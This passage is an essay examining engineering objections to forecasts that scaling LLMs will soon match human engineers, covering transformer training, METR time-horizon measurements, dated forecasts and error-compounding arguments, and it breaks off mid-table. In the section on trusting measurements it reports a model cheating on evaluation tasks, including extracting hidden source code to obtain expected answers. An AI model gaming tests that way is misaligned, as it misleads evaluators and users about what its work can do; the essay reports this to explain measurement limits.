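# Engineering objections to the claim that scaling today's AI will soon match human engineers

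## The claim, the critics and the basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on LLMs. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) while keeping the basic design. Some developers and forecasters expect scaling to produce, within a few years, systems that do an engineer's job as well as an engineer does. They often state this more broadly as a prediction of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at virtually any intellectual task.

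The expectation bundles four claims.

1. The architecture suffices: networks of the present kind can do everything that engineering takes.
2. Scaling is the route: more compute, data and parameters, in training or when the model runs, will get them there without a new idea about how machines learn.
3. The result is engineering competence, meaning the ability to take a need to a working, checked and maintainable product at a professional's standard.
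4. It comes soon, in years rather than decades.

Each of these can be wrong even if the others are right. Today's architecture might be good enough, but only with some way of learning on the job that nobody has built yet, so scaling alone would be the wrong route. Models might outdo every living mathematician and still plan the machining of a bracket badly. Or everything might happen as predicted, but later. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is much later than "within a few years", though he does not dismiss the idea.

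An objection to today's networks also does not by itself refute the predicted date. If researchers found a better design next year, AI might still match human engineers on schedule.

### How the models work and how they improve

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The network then passes these lists through dozens of layers. In each layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in their numbers in that proportion. A small sub-network then transforms each token's list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which generates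 everything an LLM writes, from sonnets to motor control code.

Pretraining sets the parameters. The training program runs through a body of text and, at each position, looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, which is zero if the network was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token an even chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The method scales so well because nobody has to label the text. The network learns facts about the world because they help it predict text. For example, a network that has captured something of how pumps work will be better at predicting the next line of a pump's service manual.

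The next stage is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which are training signals that a program can compute. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each attempt, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or an answer matches a known one. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the rest less likely. Because no person has to demonstrate a solution, the model can learn methods that nobody showed it, but the method works only on problems that a program can score. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, quoted in R&D World in 2026, said that better pretraining helps at this stage because the model starts out more capable and makes fewer mistakes while it learns from its own attempts.

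Developers can also leave the parameters unchanged and use more computation when the model runs. The model can write out a long chain of working before it answers, or make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Repeated attempts are often worthwhile for code with good tests, but a person or program still has to pick out the right attempt, and no program can do that for a list of requirements or a drawing of a housing.

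An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, carrying out the actions the model requests and returning the results to it. This software, called the harness, also supplies the instructions, the tools and some form of memory. To fix a fault in a program, for example, the model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error messages to the model's input, and the model then outputs an edit. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model's parameters usually stay fixed throughout, so what the agent learns in one session is available in the next only if the harness stored it.

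Brockman gives an example of what a good agent can do. An engineer on his team could not get an earlier model to handle low-level systems work. He gave a newer version a design document, and the model implemented the design, added monitoring, ran a profiler (a tool that measures where a program spends its time) and kept improving the result until it was what he had hoped for. This is an anecdote from a company president, with no count of the times the model went wrong. It does concern real engineering work, but the model started from a design document that a person had written.

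### What the engineer's job contains

How much lies on either side of that document is easier to see with a product in hand. Take an infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. (The figures that follow are illustrative.)

An engineer's work begins before anyone knows what to build. For example, a hospital may want fewer dosing errors on night shifts. The engineer has to turn that into testable requirements for an infusion pump, such as holding the set rate within 5%, sounding an alarm within seconds if air enters the line, and running for six hours on battery while a porter moves the patient. Some of the most important requirements, such as being able to use the pump with gloves on, never come up in meetings because the nurses take them for granted.

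Design then means choosing a motor, a pumping mechanism, sensors, a housing and the firmware (the software inside the device), and these choices constrain each other. A bigger battery makes the pump heavier, so it needs a stronger clamp. Engineers check the pump through verification and validation. Verification establishes whether the pump meets its requirements, using calculation, simulation and bench tests. Validation establishes whether those requirements were the right ones. For example, a team may discover that tired nurses type 50 when they mean 5.0 only by watching them use a prototype.

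Building the pump adds manufacturing problems. Plastic shrinks as it cools, tubing varies from batch to batch, and a technician has to be able to reach the last screw by hand. Much of what people know at this stage is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that skilled workers use but seldom write down, and what nobody writes down does not get into pretraining data. The pump then needs ten or fifteen years of maintenance. A supplier may stop making the pressure sensor, and a security patch must not alter the dosing. If a pump overdoses a patient, someone has to find out why, decide whether to recall the rest, and answer to the regulator and perhaps to a court. The manufacturer cannot hand that last duty to a model, so even with a very capable agent, a person must still understand the design well enough to sign for it.

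A program can check some of this work, especially the firmware, quickly and with little effort. It may take a year of use on the wards to find out whether the requirements were right. Evidence about LLMs comes overwhelmingly from work that can be checked quickly, but the third of the four claims is about the whole job.

### The case for the claim, as its proponents put it

In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said AGI could arrive as early as 2026 (both quoted in Fortune, 2025). Brockman later told R&D World that OpenAI was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within the next couple of years, but said it would still be "jagged", superhuman at many tasks and poor at some very basic ones. He expected the minimum level of ability to rise until AI can do almost any intellectual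 task that a person does with a computer. He also said that new releases had taken models from doing about 20% of a user's tasks to about 80%, but gave no measurement to support this.

This claim is more careful than it sounds, because "how you use your computer" covers the pump's firmware and circuit diagrams but not the moulding shop. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, was blunter about the limits. He said that AGI already exists, if it means an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

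The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, sets out the wider argument fairly in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). It holds that AI systems will automate most of the work of building better AI, that the feedback will produce systems far beyond human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and that the world will change very fast soon after. He cites substantial evidence. Frontier systems complete increasingly long software tasks. In 2026 they found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and produced a computer-checked proof that appears to settle one of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven most famous prize questions in mathematics. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reports has been independently verified. The forecasting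 record also favours the enthusiasts. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025.

The results on that list clearly show that transformers plus scaling have not stalled. But they come from software and mathematics, the fields where a program or a proof checker can check the work. They are strong evidence about the first two claims in those fields, and much weaker evidence about whether anyone will soon use the same process to produce a physical product such as a pump.

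### Who denies what

Yann LeCun, the Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think the architecture is enough. He told AFP in early 2025 that scaling up LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. In October, he told an audience in Seoul that LLMs excel at predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). He said that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in hours. LeCun has a commercial interest in this view, as Brockman has in the opposite one.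 In engineering terms, LeCun now more or less concedes that LLMs can write a pump's firmware, but not that they can design the pump.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, denies that today's architecture can match human engineers and that scaling is the way to get there. In an October 2025 lecture reported by R&D World, he argued that scaling laws are only empirical regularities, like Moore's Law, which ran out, and that LLMs go wrong when a problem departs from their training data. He pointed to the lukewarm reception of GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 4, both 2025 models that predate the mathematical results of 2026. He has not changed his mind. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus cited Altman's remark that there is probably another architecture to find, as big a gain as transformers were over earlier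 networks. The remark is weaker than a concession, because someone can expect a better architecture to be found and still think the current one will be enough.

The most detailed statement of this position from early 2025 was *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), posted on an online forum. Ruthenis held that no known avenue of progress would reach AGI, that reinforcement learning would not carry over meaningfully beyond fields with easy verification, and that LLMs would be no more than useful tools into the 2030s. He added that if mathematics were solved, he did not know what would follow, and his other predictions might fail. AI has since come much closer to meeting that condition, but this does not settle the point about verification, because mathematics is among the easiest kinds of work to verify.

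Other critics accept that AI is progressing but doubt that it will soon become dependable. Critics have long cited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, for this view, but citing him now requires care. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* describes an October 2026 post in which he said work that would have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years now takes weeks. He added that most professionals still see only a modest uplift, while about 5,000 people with access to unreleased systems feel "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". He compared that group with some 20 million people who use frontier models professionally. ilsoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* notes that these numbers are deliberately rough, and that he finds the gains clearest where the work has explicit goals, tools and checkable results. His remaining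 caution is mostly about people, who cannot review everything that thousands of agents produce.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, has changed his position less. With Sayash Kapoor, he developed the thesis that AI is a "normal technology", which spreads through an economy at the pace of institutions and working habits rather than of laboratory results. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he maintained that the framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. His argument mainly disputes that the change will come soon and does not address the architecture of today's AI.

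A last group treats physical work as a separate problem. Rodney Brooks, the MIT roboticist, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots will not learn dexterity from video, because so much human skill depends on touch. The same year, Adam Karvonen asked language models to plan how to machine a simple brass part and found serious gaps in their practical knowledge of the workshop. Brooks also sat on a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, whose report gives a theoretical basis for the concern. In its chapter on embodied AI, AAAI (2025) argued that text leaves out the mundane knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that an agent gets this knowledge only by acting in the world. The chapter also found no intrinsic obstacle to machines acting in the world at a human level.

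Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction. This describes Narayanan's position and Karpathy's current writing, but not the views of LeCun and Marcus, who think the current approach is wrong.

### What researchers thought in March 2025

The figure that critics quote most comes from the same panel's survey of AI researchers, in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reported this result.

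The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. According to AAAI, slightly over 55% chose to answer the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, so the 76% may well be based on fewer than 475 answers, from people who chose the topic. The question covers all current AI approaches, not only LLMs. It sets no date and does not mention engineering, so the answers bear on whether scaling is the way to build capable systems, but hardly at all on whether such systems will come soon.

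The survey is also old. Everyone answered before the report came out in March 2025, and therefore before the Olympiad gold medal and all the 2026 results that Williams lists, so the survey doesn't show what the same people would answer now. The reasons they gave are less dated than the percentage. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as in older AI programs. The panel also named abilities it found missing, which The Decoder lists as long-term planning, continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after training), a structured memory for past episodes, causal reasoning and interaction with the physical world.

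## How the forecast from scaling is made

Predictions that AI will match engineers within a few years come from extending measured trends. The oldest trend relates computing power to a model's loss, which is the average penalty for poor predictions. Pretraining reduces this penalty.

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

L ∝ C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and b is a constant, about 0.05 in their experiments. The relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a developer can train a few small models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying for it. But because the exponent is small, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute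 (2^(1/0.05) = 2^20).

Loss is a poor measure of usefulness because it averages over all the tokens in a body of text, and most of them have little to do with whether the work is right. In an infusion pump's firmware, a wrong sign in the line that sets the dose may add no more to the average than an odd variable name, though only the wrong sign can harm a patient. A tiny fall in the average can also reflect a large gain on a rare and difficult kind of problem. Reinforcement learning further complicates the link between loss and usefulness, because it trains for passing scores instead of low loss.

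Developers still find loss informative. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has shared how the perplexity of its base models changed over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. But no formula predicts from perplexity whether a model can debug a motor controller, so forecasters measure performance on tasks instead.

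### METR's time horizon

The measure forecasters cite most is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled people.

METR has a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. For tasks with no successful attempt, it usually uses an estimate. METR runs each model in a harness, gives it several attempts at every task and marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

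The next step is to fit a curve for each model. As METR (2026) sets it out, the probability p of success on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, though researchers dispute whether the true curve has this shape. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and a sixteenth if β is 0.5.

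A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can still consistently succeed or fail on particular two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR then plots the horizons of the leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, which corresponds to a constant doubling time. The first four rows below come from METR's January re-estimate on a larger suite (METR, 2026). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

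| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

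The doubling time depends on the starting year of the trend line. In January METR estimated it at 196 days (usually rounded to seven months) for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

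Part of the speed-up may come from the way METR measures difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but growth stayed fast afterwards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in about nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

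A more general objection to reading the line as steady growth in ability comes from *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which argues that no measure of AI works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. Hours of human work are easy to understand, but the doublings are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

### Extending the line to a month of work

A full-time working month is about 167 hours. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in early 2026, reaching 167 hours would take log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. That would take 14 months at four months per doubling, until mid-2027, or 24 months at seven months per doubling, until spring 2028.

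The 80% horizon is a better starting point than the 50% horizon, because an engineer who failed half the time would not keep the job. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos Preview at four hours on METR's 80% chart. Reaching a working month would take another 5.4 doublings, or 22 months at the faster rate and 38 at the slower one, which gives a date of early 2028 or mid-2029. Starting from three hours instead of four would add only two or three months.

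A month is still too short to develop a whole product, but it might be enough for the pump's motor controller, from specification to tested code. If the complete pump took ten engineer-years, or about 20,000 hours, the length of task a model can do would have to double seven more times, which would take another 28 to 48 months. A model can't reach that length by doing many small jobs. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because each step in a long task depends on the steps before it.

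Forecasters who relied on the slower trend have recently been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this guess was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at 12 hours, though she did not take that number literally.

### How far to trust the measurements

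The calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and in January METR had measured human times for only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Because there are so few long tasks, METR's choices about the analysis affect the results. When METR left out its publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems. METR also tried counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This could only improve the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell to nine hours because the fitted curve became steeper. METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans are also noisy. METR thinks 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that correcting for the noise might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%.

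If these errors make a horizon wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by only one doubling time, or four to seven months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous forum analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), included the uncertainty about human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

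Cheating is harder to deal with. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The gap between the lowest and highest is at least 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress even at the faster rate.

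For an engineer, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible choice, because firmware that passes its tests only because the model found the answer key will not run a pump. This scoring may still understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

METR acknowledges that the tasks are also cleaner than real work, because they are self-contained, they have clear success criteria, and the people who set the times had little context. An engineer who already knows a project may be much faster. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when judges assessed the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

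OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate on the company's own research work rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to these rates, with each range's midpoint as the task length, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours. That is a doubling roughly every five months, close to the trend on METR's tests. But in the same rough fit, the 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

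A curve fitted to two points could easily be wrong, and the 80% values lie outside the range of the data. But Naam reaches a similar conclusion from a fuller analysis of OpenAI's figures. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He estimates that forecasts based on METR's trend are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Differences in how well people know the work might explain a factor of ten, but not the whole gap.

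The 80% horizon must double 9.3 times to grow from 16 minutes to a working month. Starting in October 2026, it would get there in late 2029 if it doubles every four months, or in early 2032 if it doubles every seven. Even these dates assume that the horizon will grow as fast on real work as it has on METR's tests, and Naam's evidence indicates that it has grown more slowly on real work.

The trend may also be slower outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for designing a pump housing were 100 times shorter than for software, it would be 6.6 doublings behind, or two to four years. Epoch AI, a research group that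 tracks AI trends, gives another reason for caution about the faster rate. It found acceleration in three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

METR has since tried to widen its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where the work needs judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Designing a good test is very close to what an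 engineer does when validating a pump, so this result is more relevant to the forecast than another coding score.

### Whether the inputs can keep growing

All of these dates assume that developers can keep adding resources. The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because recent gains came from reinforcement learning and from letting models work longer before they answer. Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of the training budget, so developers could increase it tenfold, more than once, without greatly raising the total cost. Once it is a large part, it can grow only as fast as the whole budget. It is also inefficient, since a long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail, whereas pretraining corrects the network at every token. Letting models work longer costs money every time someone uses them.

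Epoch AI has been more optimistic about supply. In 2024 it examined electricity, chip production, data and the delays inside very large training runs. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits. By the power law above, 10,000 times the compute would cut the pretraining loss by 37%. These findings are evidence against supply running out within a few years, but they don't address Ord's point that each further gain from reinforcement learning will take more compute.

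If compute doubled half as often as before, and horizons depended on compute alone, the horizon's doubling time would rise from four months to eight. The 80% horizon would then reach a working month in late 2029, after 43 months instead of 22. Better algorithms would shorten that time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who expect rapid change, wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that they expected growth in both training compute and human labour to slow.

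Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the company's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI-assisted research. However, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings may be compatible, since spending also pays for staff and experiments.

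Running costs may limit the use of these systems sooner than training costs limit their development. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the 90th percentile was $23,000. Over 21 working days, that is about $50,000 and $480,000. OpenAI's own costs may well be lower, and its researchers value the tools enough that the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep them for three months. A pump manufacturer paying list prices would need to be very sure of the result before spending $480,000 a month on one engineer's use.

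### The dated forecasts

The AI Futures Project uses these trends to forecast dates for specific milestones. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. He thought reaching that point would require an 80% horizon of one year. If that means a working year of about 2,000 hours, getting there from four hours takes nine doublings, or three years at a steady four months each. His date was earlier than that, so it required the trend to speed up.

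His group has since lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what time horizon, if any finite one, would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates forward in November after METR's findings about Anthropic. They all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. "Superhuman AI Researcher" roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They wrote the forecast quickly and warned of possible modelling errors.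 The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, reported much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute surveyed them in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. It has said elsewhere that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

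Different definitions explain little of this gap. The institute's panel defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI Futures Project's white-collar milestone is at least as demanding, requiring AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, yet the group thinks it could well arrive some twenty years sooner. The two groups therefore disagree about how fast AI will improve at office work. Because the institute's definition excludes mainly physical occupations, even its later dates do not cover the people who would build the pump.

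## How errors add up over a long task

Models fail more often on longer tasks, and the simplest explanation is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. In 2023 LeCun turned this into an argument that scaling cannot fix LLMs. The models are autoregressive, the technical term for generating text one token at a time. LeCun pictured all possible sequences of tokens as a tree in which only some branches lead to correct answers. If each new token has a probability e of leaving those branches, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

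P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

However small e is, this falls towards zero as n grows. LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on a slide for a talk at Harvard. In an earlier Twitter thread, reposted on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce e, but argued that only a non-autoregressive model could remove the problem.

The formula holds if every token carries the same risk of error, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. LeCun's slides for a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors", which the Harvard slide leaves out. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these conditions when a verifier checks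 their work.

The condition that errors can't be repaired is the easiest to doubt. If an agent writes a faulty line in the infusion pump's firmware and corrects it after a failed test, the finished firmware is correct, so even in LeCun's picture the agent never left the correct branches. Therefore e counts only the errors that nothing corrects later, and it depends on the available tools and tests as well as on the network.

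### Small gains per step make tasks much longer

The same formula also supports scaling. If p is the chance of getting one step right, the number of steps a model can complete at a success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693, and at 99.99% about 6,930. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success.

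*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for scaling on this relationship. Doubling the length of task a model can complete requires halving its error rate per step, so each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, for example from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. Scores on short tests can therefore flatten while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

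The researchers then tested how long models last on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and did not let the models write out any working.

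All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes, which means its accuracy averaged at most 95.5% per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though their first-turn accuracy had almost no room to improve.

### Self-conditioning

The models became less accurate between turn 1 and turn 15, so the risk of error per turn rose instead of staying constant. The cause was either the growing length of the input or the mistakes in it.

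To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a network to continue a text's existing pattern, so a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

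Scaling alone did not stop models from making more errors after earlier ones. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in that history rose. LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error probability e, is too optimistic for such models because each error raises the risk of the next.

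Reasoning before answering did fix this problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained to write out their working were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when the earlier answers were right. Reinforcement learning may have helped by training the models to get the right answer, which weakens their tendency to continue whatever came before. It may also have helped that the software removed the working from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. Showing ordinary models only the last few turns also improved their accuracy. Telling models to check their earlier answers worked less well, because the checks took up space in the input and sometimes contained new errors.

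Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without writing out their working, no model could add more than six numbers at 80% accuracy, not even the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. When they did write it out, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally likely to make a mistake on each number, it made about one error in 9,750 additions. These are all 2025 models, so the systems of late 2026 may do better.

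A running total is much simpler than engineering, and the scoring gave no credit for correcting a mistake. To see whether self-conditioning matters in more realistic work, the researchers read failed agent runs that others had annotated. They judged that something like it caused about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for a general assistant, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. No experiment confirmed these judgements, and an agent can also repeat itself because it has no better plan. Still, if an engineering agent wrongly decides that the pump's motor driver is faulty and stores this in its notes, every later session starts from the mistake.

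### Why errors are not independent

Self-conditioning links errors through the text a model has already written. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that errors can also be linked inside the network. Attention applies the same fixed matrices of numbers to every token. If these matrices handle the digit 7 slightly wrong, for example, the same small error recurs at every 7. These errors add up as the input grows, instead of canceling out, until the total is large enough for the network to pick a wrong token.

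From this picture and some assumptions about how the errors are distributed, they derived a formula for accuracy a on a task of length c:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of wrong directions in which the output can plausibly drift, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. With q = 2, the formula reduces to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table compares this case with LeCun's formula. Both are set to give 50% at 100 steps.

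| Steps | Independent errors | Accumulating errors (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
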